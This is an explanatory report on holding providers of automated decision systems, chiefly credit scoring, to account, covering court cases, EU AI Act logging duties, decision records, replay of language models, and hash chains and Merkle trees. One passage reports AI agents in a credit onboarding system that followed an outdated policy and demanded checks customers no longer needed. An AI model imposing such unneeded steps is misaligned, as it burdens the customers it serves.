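# Accountability for automated decisions: technical evidence of non-compliance and the responsibility of providers

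## What must be shown before a provider answers for a decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a human makes by relying heavily on the software's output. Banks refuse loans this way, employers screen job applicants and public agencies set benefits. The organisation that uses the system to decide about people, the deployer, often buys the system or its results from another company, the provider. When a decision looks wrong, the affected person or a regulator may want an answer from the provider as well as the deployer. To get an answer from the provider, they need technical evidence of what the software did and a legal reason why the provider, rather than somebody else, must answer for it.

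For example, an applicant asks a bank for a loan. The bank sends the applicant's details to a scoring company, whose statistical model gives a score of 612. The bank requires 620, so it refuses. The scoring company runs its model on computers rented from a cloud company. The applicant sees only a letter from the bank. The bank knows its own threshold and whether an employee looked at the file, but usually not how the model produced the score. The scoring company knows the inputs and their weights. The cloud company may know which program ran on which machine and when, but nothing about the applicant.

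A real dispute much like this one reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It declined to disclose the elements of the calculation or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

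### Accountability, transparency and explanation

This report uses "accountability" in the narrow sense that the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or ombudsman. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the last condition because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from supplying information voluntarily. The forum need not impose the sanction, or even have the power to. For example, an ombudsman who can only publish a finding may still cause real trouble for an agency.

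In the loan case, the actors are the bank and the scoring company, and the forum is a court or a data protection authority. The applicant can ask questions but cannot pass a binding judgement, so the applicant needs to bring the matter before a body that can. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies Bovens's model to algorithmic systems and points out that any form of record-keeping can support accountability if the records help an actor give its account to a forum. Even detailed logs do not meet that condition if no forum will ever see them.

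Transparency is weaker than accountability, because a scoring company could publish its source code without anyone in particular having the job of reading it, questioning the company or penalising it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019) treats transparency as a tool for accountability and lists seven things it might cover, including the data, the algorithms, the system's goals and its outcomes. According to the study, releasing code would probably seldom tell people much, because even experts cannot explain why a complex model produced a particular result.

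An explanation is narrower still, because it concerns one result and one person. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a later judgment, sets out what European data protection law requires of an explanation. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might. The loan applicant, for example, could be told that a card balance €2,000 lower would have produced a score of 621. Such a statement is useful, but it is still the company's own account. It may accurately describe a model other than the one that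 ran on the day, or a model that breaks the law.

### The four elements of a case

A claimant or regulator has to establish which rule applied to the decision, what the system did, that this broke the rule, and whose act it was. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a similar list from the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, and applying standards to conduct. Rules of proof sometimes shift part of the burden to the provider, but all four points must still be settled, and a case can fail on any of them.

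An applicant who can prove that a lender's scoring model gives one ethnic group lower scores without good reason must still identify a rule that this breaks. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for decades contained an "effects test", under which a lender's practice could break the Act through its discriminatory effect alone, without any intent to discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test with effect from 21 July 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports. The applicant's statistics could therefore support a claim under the test only if the bank refused the loan before that date. Four organisations are challenging the change in court, with the last brief due on 12 January 2027, so the test may return. Liability for effects also survives under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's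 *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026), so a mortgage applicant may have a rule to invoke when an applicant for a car loan does not.

An applicant can have a clear rule and still lack the facts to show that it was broken. She may suspect that the scoring company counted a debt that was paid off last year, but a score of 612 is consistent with both that mistake and many lawful calculations. If the company has since retrained its model, running the application again might give 627, which proves little about how the original score was calculated. OQ's complaint against SCHUFA rested on her score and a rough outline of the method. The data protection authority in Hesse took almost twenty months to reject it, on the ground that no breach of the German provision on scoring had been established.

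A claimant can also have all the facts and still be unable to show a breach of that provision. As the CJEU quoted it, the German law allowed a score only if the data were demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and did not consist exclusively of address data. A complete record might show that the applicant's postcode lowered the score from 627 to 612. That would not break the ban on scores based exclusively on address data if the model also used payment history, even though many people would call it unfair. The claimant would have to argue that the postcode was irrelevant or rely on another rule. The European Parliamentary Research Service describes the technical side of accountability as largely about whether a system behaves according to its specification. That is a sound description of what engineers can check, but a system that follows its specification exactly can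 still break the law if the specification itself is unlawful.

Providers have their best defence on the last element, whose act it was, and two courts have recently reached opposite conclusions on it. The CJEU interpreted Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions made solely by automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information. The court held that the score itself is the automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. It was also concerned that if only the bank decided, people would lose protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score and the bank, which would have to, generally could not. The court did not decide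 whether SCHUFA had breached Article 22, so OQ had not yet won. The article has exceptions, including one for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and the court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law met that standard.

The American case is *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, to move in with her. The landlord, WinnResidential, rejected him after CoreLogic's screening product, CrimSAFE, reported a criminal record. The record was a pending shoplifting charge that was later withdrawn, and more than a year passed before he could move in. Arroyo argued that this kind of screening falls more heavily on Hispanic applicants and that CoreLogic was liable under the Fair Housing Act.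 The court agreed that the Act can apply to companies that are not landlords, but she lost on causation. The Act requires a direct relation between conduct and harm, so liability stops at the first step in the causal chain. The refusal also depended on the landlord's choices, because WinnResidential had decided which offences counted and how far back to look, and it could accept an applicant whatever the report contained.

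There is an awkward detail in the record. When Arroyo first complained to a state commission, WinnResidential denied knowing the facts behind the criminal background findings, because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. The landlord disclaimed the knowledge and CoreLogic disclaimed the decision, which is very close to the gap that worried the European judges. (Arroyo did reach a settlement with the landlord.)

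The two courts applied different statutes, so neither ruling refutes the other. The facts also differ. CoreLogic's customer set the criteria, whereas the scoring company in the loan case picks the inputs and weights and leaves the bank only the cut-off. That makes the scoring company look more like SCHUFA than like CoreLogic, though under the American test the bank's final decision would still come between the score and the refusal. Much would depend on evidence of how the bank had treated earlier applicants with low scores. If it had approved 4 of the last 1,000 applicants who scored below 620, it would be hard to deny that it draws strongly on the score, whereas 300 approvals would make the refusal look much more like the bank's own decision.

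The cloud company is the least likely of the three to answer for the 612. *Towards Accountable Systems* (Eyers, Millard and colleagues, 2018) describes a seminar where computer scientists and lawyers tried to decide who should answer for a home camera that opens the door by recognising faces. They listed fourteen candidates, from designers and cloud providers to courts, and gave three grounds for holding any of them accountable: knowledge, control and proximity. A cloud company controls the machines but ordinarily knows nothing about the loan. It would be a defendant if, say, it had started the wrong version of the model, and otherwise mainly a witness. Even finding out that it was involved can take work, because there is still little research on who supplies whom in AI (*Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, 2026).

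### Rules about procedure and rules about outcomes

Some rules govern how a system reaches a decision. They may require the bank to apply the same threshold to everyone, for instance, or the scoring company to leave religion out of the calculation. Other rules forbid unjustified gaps between groups in the results, whatever method produced them. American lawyers call liability under this second kind of rule disparate-impact liability. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center, describes it as liability for practices that are neutral on their face but adversely affect people because of a protected status. The GDPR contains both kinds of rule. Article 22 bars the use of sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin in automated decisions, with exceptions, and a recital calls for measures to prevent discriminatory effects.

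A single decision can prove a breach of a procedural rule. If the record of the applicant's file shows that religion was an input, or that the applicant faced a threshold of 640 when everyone else faced 620, the claimant needs no statistics. Proving a breach of an outcome rule takes many decisions and some knowledge of who belongs to which group. For example, if 640 of 1,000 applicants from one group reach the 620 threshold and only 480 of 1,000 from another do, proof that every file went through the same model with the same inputs and cut-off would not address the claim about outcomes. A model that uses a forbidden input breaks the procedural rule even if its results show no gap between groups.

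The gap in approval rates does not settle a case about outcomes by itself either. Under the Second Circuit's test for Fair Housing Act claims, the claimant must first show that a practice causes a discriminatory effect. The defendant may then show that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest, and the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest with less discriminatory effect. For the loan, the claimant would first need approval figures by group, the defendant would then need evidence that the score predicts repayment, and the claimant would probably then need an alternative model with a smaller gap. Records of individual decisions supply some of the data for this evidence, but the rest has to come from testing.

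### Hashes and digital signatures

Nearly all the technical evidence uses two basic tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint of data. A program reads a file of any length and returns a string of fixed length, 64 characters for the widely used function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing 612 to 613 anywhere in it gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. So the scoring company can send a regulator the hash of a decision record on the day of the decision and keep the record itself private. If a dispute comes two years later, the company hands over the record, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. A match shows that the record has not changed since the company sent the hash, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. If the company kept the only copy of the hash, a match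 shows nothing, because the company could have replaced both. A hash also hides its contents only when there are too many possibilities to try. Anyone could hash every number from 0 to 999 and see that 612 gives the matching hash, so engineers add random data before hashing.

A digital signature is a code that shows who vouched for a piece of data and that the data have not changed since. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Software uses the secret key to compute the signature, normally from the hash of the data, and anyone can check the result with the published key. Suppose the scoring company signs a message giving the application number, the score of 612, the model version and the time. The check will fail if the bank later changes the score to 602, and the scoring company will struggle to claim that it sent 630. However, a signature on a false record is still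 valid, and a thief with the secret key can sign as the company. The time in the message is only the signer's claim unless an outsider confirms it. The signature links the score to the scoring company but does not settle whether the refusal was legally the scoring company's act or the bank's.

| Technical evidence | What it is | Elements it can help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | The stored facts about one decision: inputs, rule or model version, settings, output, human action and time | Which rule applied (through the date and the threshold then in force); what the system did; breach of a procedural rule; whose act it was (whether a bank employee exercised any judgement) |
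| Tamper-evident log | A sequence of records or other system events, built so that anyone checking it can detect a changed or deleted entry | What the system did; breach of an outcome rule, if the log covers many applicants and their groups are known; whose act it was, if each company signs its own entries |
| Provenance | The recorded history of where the data, model and outputs came from | What the system did (for example, which lender reported the paid-off debt); whose act it was |
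| Commitment with a zero-knowledge proof | A code, published in advance, that fixes a secret scoring rule, and a later proof that this rule gives 612 for the applicant's data without revealing the rule | Which rule applied, where the rule is the company's own declared one; what the system did; breach of a procedural rule, or compliance with it |
| Attestation | A statement, signed by a processor, of which program it is running | What the system did (which model produced the 612); whose act it was, in part |
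| Outside testing | Sending the system many applications, or collecting its past results, and comparing the outputs | Breach of an outcome rule; signs that a forbidden input has influence; what the system does in general, though seldom what it did on the day |

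## What a record of an automated decision must contain

A decision record holds the facts about one decision. Suppose the bank turned the applicant down on 3 March 2026, and she suspects that the scoring company counted a debt she had already paid off. The table shows an invented example of a useful record of that refusal. For each field, it also shows what nobody could find out later if that field were missing.

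| Field | Entry for the refused loan | Question that nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Monthly income €2,900 (application form); card balance €4,300 (credit register, read 3 March); unpaid debt €1,850 (reported by a phone company, read 3 March) | Did the score count the debt, and who supplied the wrong figure? |
| Model version | Version 4.2, with the hash of the model file | Which model should an expert examine, now that the company uses version 5? |
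| Settings | Years in current job: blank on the form, treated as 0 | Did the score follow from her data or from a default that somebody chose? |
| Score | 612 | Did the bank receive the figure that the scoring company sent? |
| Threshold | 620, from version 9 of the bank's lending policy | Did the bank treat her like everyone else? |
| Reasons given | Unpaid debt; high card balance | Did the bank's letter name the factors that actually lowered the score? |
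| Human action | Employee opened the file for 40 seconds, had power to approve the loan, did not | Did the bank exercise any judgement of its own? |
| Time | Score at 14:02:11; refusal at 14:09:30 | Which rules were in force, and did the employee act before or after the score arrived? |

The inputs need the most care. If the record holds only the figure of €1,850, the applicant can show that the debt went into the calculation, but not whether the phone company reported it wrongly or the scoring company missed a correction. The record also needs the date the figure was read, because if the phone company corrects its entry in April, anyone who looks it up after that will find nothing wrong.

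Settings are easy to leave out of the record. Here the applicant left a box blank, and the software read the blank as zero years in her job. If the model would have given her a score of 623 using the average of four years, she lost the loan because of a default that an engineer chose, and that default would not appear in her data or the model file.

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU asked whether the bank draws strongly on the credit score when deciding on a loan. A note that an employee "confirmed" a refusal shows very little about this. It is more useful to record what the employee saw, whether she could have approved the loan anyway, and what she did.

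Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a standard format with much the same content. It adds fields for other systems that took part and for how confident the system was. Confidence could matter here because, if the model's margin of error is 15 points, a score of 612 is hard to tell apart from a pass. Solozobov compared the format with more than 25 existing ones and found that none of them covered all four of the model, the business rules, the links between systems and the oversight of the decision. Solozobov also chose the criteria, so the comparison is weak evidence for the format. The gap is still plausible, because the model's log, the bank's lending rules and the employee's case notes usually sit in separate software, and often nobody has the job of joining them.

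### Records from before and after the decision

Even a complete record of what happened on 3 March would not show why anyone thought that years in a job belonged in a credit score. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that organisations should keep records of the whole process, from the initial idea for a system to complaints about its decisions, so that an outsider can review it. They call this reviewability, an idea that comes from English administrative law. Judges who review a public body's decision mostly examine whether the body reached it properly, for example by considering everything relevant and ignoring everything irrelevant, rather than whether the decision was right. A judge can do this without knowing what the official was thinking, and Cobbe and colleagues think that a reviewer can often do the same without knowing how a model works inside.

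They divide the process into four stages, each with its own records:

- **Commissioning:** why the bank wanted automated scoring, what risks it assessed beforehand, and what its contract with the scoring company provides.
- **Model building:** where the training data came from, which inputs the engineers chose or rejected, how they tested the model and which definition of fairness they used.
- **Decision-making:** the inputs and outputs, what the bank's staff saw and did, and what happened to the applicant afterwards.
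- **Investigation:** who audited the system, what they found, what the company disclosed and what it changed.

The decision record in the table belongs to the third stage. The other stages matter because, as Cobbe and colleagues argue, problems often start outside the model. Even an explanation of the 612 that correctly listed the applicant's postcode as a factor could not show that an engineer had warned during testing that postcodes correlated with ethnic origin, or that the bank was using a model built for phone contracts. Those facts would be in a test report and a contract. Cobbe and colleagues also object that explanations leave the affected person to understand and challenge the model, when most people care about the purpose and outcome of the process and have little choice about going through it. They insist on records of what actually happened because staff often depart from the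 written procedure.

The framework has a weakness as a source of evidence against a provider, because Cobbe and colleagues ask for "contextually appropriate" records and deliberately do not specify which records qualify. A company that expects complaints may decide that very few records are appropriate, and a claimant would struggle to show that the company had fallen short.

### What European law requires companies to log

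The EU's AI Act of 2024 removes some of that choice. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with software for hiring and public benefits. Three of its articles deal with logs.

Article 12 sets a design requirement for high-risk systems, which, in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use.

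Under Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs the deployer controls. The scoring company would therefore keep its log of the calculation, and the bank would keep any log it has.

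Six months is short compared with the almost twenty months that OQ's complaint about SCHUFA took. A company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted them long before the complaint ended. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, contrasts the six-month minimum with Article 18, which requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years. An investigator who arrives in the third year may therefore find a full description of how the system produces scores but no record of how it produced the disputed score. A court might decide that six months does not suit the purpose of a loan, but nobody has tested that.

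The Act is even less demanding about content. Article 12 lists minimum entries, such as the start and end of each use, but only for remote biometric identification, for example face recognition in a crowd. Mahale concludes that the Act sets no minimum content for credit scoring.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union adopted a regulation that postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. The lawmakers cited delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the scoring company's model is on the market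 in November 2027, the company may never have to keep a log for it. Much will depend on whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change.

Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain the role that a high-risk system played in a decision about them. Mahale points out that the delay leaves a gap of sixteen months between 2 August 2026, when this right began to apply, and the date from which anyone has to keep the logs that an explanation would rest on. The exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act, so a bank could argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to its scoring system either. For now the applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR, which already entitled the phone customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case to an explanation.

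Technical standards could supply the missing detail. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies for one on logging, but its request, quoted by Mahale, covers only the elements of Article 12 and adds no detail about content. The main candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging events in AI systems. Voting on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), ended in February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had reached the final draft stage by June. The German standards body's project entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, now gives the international text a 2026 number, but the European version is still a final draft, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists its publication date as 14 June 2027. A separate European draft, prEN 18229-1, was open for public comment until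 20 August 2026. Following a standard creates a presumption of compliance with the Act only once the EU has listed it in its Official Journal, and Mahale found none listed there.

### What a lawful log can settle

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a log can satisfy the logging duty and still be useless for establishing the facts a legal finding depends on. The argument covers yes-or-no questions about particular events. To answer one, a record must show which legal category the events belong to and how they relate to each other. For example, if someone claims that a scoring company used health data, the log might show only that the software opened file 7731 and then returned a score of 612. A court would still not know whether the file contained health data or whether the software used it to calculate the score.

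Suppose the scoring company's log for 3 March has three lines, showing that the company received application 48213 at 14:02:09, called the model at 14:02:10 and returned a score of 612 at 14:02:11. The company could argue with some force that this log meets Article 12, because the company and the bank can use it to watch for breakdowns, delays and drifting scores. A regulator might fairly object that nobody could spot a risk of discrimination from it, but could not point to a compulsory field that the company had left out.

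The three lines show that the scoring company took part, that it sent 612 rather than 630, and that 612 is below the bank's threshold, so "settles nothing" would be too strong. But Janssen is right about the questions most likely to be in dispute, which are whether the debt counted, whether the model used health data, and whether anyone at the bank could have overruled the score.

The argument is also partly true by definition, because Janssen defines a bare log as one that lacks the two kinds of information and then shows that it cannot be used to answer questions that depend on them. Janssen accepts that the point would be trivial if real logs normally contained both. A planned experiment would give three panels of experts less complete and more complete records of the same cases, but it has no results yet.

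*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a real system of AI agents that checked new customers for a consumer credit product. The system logged what the agents did, but an internal audit found that nobody could trace the log entries to decisions about particular customers. It also found that the agents had been consulting an out-of-date policy and demanding checks from customers who no longer needed them. Recording the policy version in the log would make that sort of mistake much easier to find.

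Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks what it would take to check a company's claim about its own system. Suppose the scoring company says that it scored every applicant in March with version 4.2. A single authentic record of an applicant scored that month with version 4.1 contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor would need a record for every applicant, and evidence from outside the scoring company, such as the bank's own list of requests, to show that no applicant is missing from the records. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, the claim is undecidable.

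In Zhao's worked example, an AI agent sends emails that a person is supposed to approve. The log entry for one email has no reference number, and the log that might have held the approval was lost when the firm moved its storage. No one can then determine from the logs whether a person approved that email, however much else the firm logged. The rule can help applicants, since one record of non-compliance can be enough for them, while the company needs a complete set of records showing that it complied. However, the scoring company writes most of the records in which evidence of non-compliance would have to appear.

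A record can have every field in the table and still be worthless. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists ten questions that the record of a contested decision should answer. Most match fields in the table, but Brandes also wants the record to show where the person can challenge the decision and what the decision does not establish. (A score of 612 does not establish that the applicant would fail to repay.) Software can check whether the fields are present and agree with each other. A reader has to judge whether the answers are specific enough to use, and only evidence from outside the record can show whether they are true. Brandes invented a dispute and wrote a false record of it that changed a dissenting vote to agreement. The record passed every automatic check.

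Whether the decision was right is a separate matter. An honest record of a bad decision is exactly what a claimant wants.

Brandes also looked at 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in an EU database after restricting content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", which is French for "empty". The sample is small, a language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, and content moderation differs from lending. Still, the results give some idea of what might happen if the EU made "reasons" a compulsory field in credit logs and did nothing else.

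### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law affects records indirectly, through what a lender must tell the applicant. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must be able to state its specific principal reasons, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". If a refusal letter gives low income as the reason, but the record shows that income took 3 points off the score and an unpaid debt took off 40, the record proves that the letter is wrong. The duty falls on the lender, which can meet it only if the scoring company sends the factors along with the score.

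In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular saying that lenders using AI or other complex models could not pick reasons from the sample form's checklist if those reasons did not match the real ones. The Bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with other guidance. As Guda and colleagues point out, the requirement to give the real reasons is in Regulation B itself, and the 2026 amendments that removed the effects test left it unchanged. An applicant can no longer cite the circular as the regulator's current view, but she can make the same argument from the text of the regulation.

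Finding the principal reason for a decision is harder when several AI agents share the work. If one agent fetches documents, another summarises them and a third decides, the real reason for a refusal may be that the first agent left something out. Guda and colleagues report that none of the agent software in their deployment produced records good enough for a refusal letter without extra work. They eventually used the messages between agents, rather than the calls to each model, as the main evidence.

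### Running the decision again

With a complete record, an expert can run the decision again, which engineers call replay. This is easy for an ordinary scoring model, because the same inputs, version and settings give 612 every time. The expert can also remove the debt and rerun the model. If the score rises to 631, the bank refused the applicant because of the debt, but if it rises only to 615, the bank would have refused her anyway.

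Replaying the decision confirms that 612 follows from the recorded inputs, but not that the inputs were right. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that many logs contain enough to reproduce a decision but too little to judge whether the model suited the task or whether the right data were available.

Replay is much less reliable if the scoring company uses a large language model, say to read bank statements and suggest a score. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so a second run may pick different tokens. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely token.

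Even then the answers can vary. Mahale reports a 2025 experiment in which Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed because the server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round at each step, so the order can slightly change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 typically comes out as 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. With software whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. This works only on the same type of processor with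 the same software versions, so the record has to name those too.

The model itself may also have changed by the time of the dispute. A company that offers a language model over the internet can update it without changing its name, or retire the old version so that nobody can run it. If the scoring company rents the model from somebody else, it may not know about the change. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on this kind of dependence and warn that a provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show that it complies with the AI Act.

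A replay that does not reproduce the recorded score does not prove that the record is false. If 1,000 reruns of the original model all give scores between 609 and 616, below the 620 needed for a loan, the applicant would have been refused anyway. If 300 of them reach 620, she lost the loan partly by chance, which she would probably want a court to know.

Chance also makes it harder to find out which step caused a refusal. Mahale shows this with an invented chain of four steps. One step retrieves a fact, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The last step copies that fact nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two values. The other two steps, including the first, do nothing. Suppose the outcome was 1. If an investigator reruns the chain from the first step with fresh random choices, the average outcome is 0.5. The first step therefore seems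 to have an effect of −0.5, the same as the retrieval step.

The investigator can separate the two by changing one step and reusing the original random choices for the steps after it. The useless step then correctly shows no effect, while the retrieval step still shows −0.5. This method also fails in about one run in ten, when the last step reversed the fact. Its influence then cancels out that of the retrieval, so the decisive step also shows zero. Mahale therefore wants the record to state how the software generated each random choice. According to Mahale, this costs nothing if planned at the design stage but cannot be added later. Nobody has yet tried the proposal on a live system, and the AI Act does not require it.

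### The cost of keeping more

Storage is hardly an obstacle for an ordinary scoring model. At 5 kilobytes a record, a million applications take up 5 gigabytes. Language models can need far more. One of Mahale's requirements is to keep the probabilities that the model gave to all possible tokens at each step, which makes the analysis of reruns more precise. With 100,000 possible tokens and 4 bytes for each, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 400 megabytes, and a million such answers 400 terabytes. A summary would take less space, and Mahale expects the requirement to keep all the probabilities to be the first that companies try to negotiate down.

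Solozobov suggests a light record for every decision, a fuller one for a sample of the events that cross some threshold, and a complete one for high-stakes decisions. Sampling makes sense for a system that checks thousands of card payments a second, but it would be a mistake for loans. If a bank kept full records of one refusal in twenty, nineteen out of twenty people who complained would have little evidence to support their case. Loan refusals are serious enough, and few enough, to justify a complete record each time.

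Privacy is the better argument against keeping everything. A full record of a loan application may show what the applicant earns, what she owes and whom she pays. The GDPR requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it, and the amended AI Act leaves those rules in place. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could do harm if they leaked and could attract police and surveillance agencies. They also warn that a reviewer given too much material may understand less of it. Companies can reduce the privacy risk by logging only a hash and keeping the data in a separate store with tighter access. But if they later delete the data, nobody will be able to tell from the hash alone what it was.

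Evidence of discrimination raises the sharpest conflict, because it depends on sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The European Union's July 2026 regulation added Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may not pass the data to other parties, and they must delete it when they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. So if the scoring company fixes a bias in its model, it must then delete the data that an earlier applicant would want as proof. The article neither forbids nor requires the company to keep the summary figures, which would often be enough proof for the applicant.

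A sensible retention period for the decision record itself would be the time within which the applicant can still bring a claim. Six months will often be too short. Mahale proposes ten years, to match the retention period for the technical documentation, but has not worked out whether the GDPR would allow it.

Fuller records also give a company more to falsify. Brandes cites a survey in which Chappidi and colleagues asked 100 practitioners how record-keeping had affected their organisations. Most of those who had noticed a change thought it was for the better. But some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records, and in one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

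## How to make a log that cannot be altered unnoticed

Staff can change records before an audit and restore them afterwards only if nobody outside the company can compare the two versions. The scoring company writes its own log, keeps it on machines it controls, and may one day be the defendant in a case that depends on it. If the applicant sues over the refusal of 3 March, the company will know which record hurts its defence. In an ordinary database, an administrator could replace the unpaid debt of €1,850 with a zero and leave no trace. Cryptography can let somebody else detect that edit, though not prevent it, if that person kept a small piece of data from before the edit and checks the log against it.

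### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The software hashes each new record, joins the result to the previous link of the chain, and hashes the two together to make the next link. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining:

link(n) = H( link(n−1) ‖ H(record n) )

Every link therefore depends on every record before it. If the applicant's record is number 500 of the 1,000 that the company wrote on 3 March, changing her score from 612 to 602 changes every link from number 500 to number 1,000.

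If the scoring company keeps the whole chain to itself, it can still change record 500 unnoticed by recomputing the rest of the chain, which takes a fraction of a second. Sending link 1,000 to the bank and the regulator on the evening of 3 March prevents this, because an altered log would not match the link they hold. Engineers call this link, which is only 32 bytes long, the head of the log.

A single record in a long chain is awkward to check. To show that record 500 belongs to the chain that ends in link 1,000, the company has to hand over the hash of every later record. That is fine for a day's records but not for a large log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the example of a log with 80 million entries. The proof for a randomly chosen entry would contain 40 million hashes on average and take up about 800 megabytes, compared with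 about 3 kilobytes in the paper's own design.

### Merkle trees

That design builds on the Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top hash, the root, changes if any entry changes. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only the root is left. The root serves as the head of the log.

Take a log of eight records with hashes h1 to h8, and write h12 for the hash of h1 and h2 joined together. Suppose the applicant's record is the third. To prove that it is in the log, the scoring company hands over the record and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. Her expert then does the following:

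1. Hash the record to get h3.
2. Join h3 to h4 and hash them to get h34.
3. Join h12 to h34 and hash them to get h1234.
4. Join h1234 to h5678 and hash them to get the root.

If the result equals the root that the bank received on 3 March, the record was in the log that day and has not changed since. This is called an inclusion proof. The company cannot invent three hashes that lead from a different record to the same root, because it would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

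The proof that a decision is in the log grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. Twenty doublings make room for 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of 1,000,000 decisions takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs from PunkGo, a program that logs what AI agents do on a personal computer. For a log of 10,000 entries, the proof contained 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, as predicted. Making it took 19 milliseconds, mostly because the software loaded every stored hash before picking out the 14 it needed.

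An inclusion proof does not expose other people's records, only hashes derived from them. But one of those hashes (h4 in the example) is computed directly from another applicant's record, so the company still has to add random data to each record before hashing it. The software should also put one marker in front of each record and a different one in front of each pair of hashes. Without these markers, someone could present two joined hashes from the middle of the tree as a record.

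A consistency proof shows that an old version of the log is the beginning of a newer one. Suppose the log had six records at noon and eight in the evening. The noon root is the hash of h1234 and h56. The evening root is the hash of h1234 and h5678, where h5678 is the hash of h56 and h78. The company gives the bank h1234, h56 and h78, from which the bank can compute both roots. Since the same h1234 and h56 go into each root, the first six records cannot have changed during the afternoon. For a log of a million records, the proof needs at most about 40 hashes.

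Publishing heads regularly also helps establish when a record was added. If the company publishes a head every hour, an expert can tell which two heads the applicant's record was added between, without relying on the record's own timestamp.

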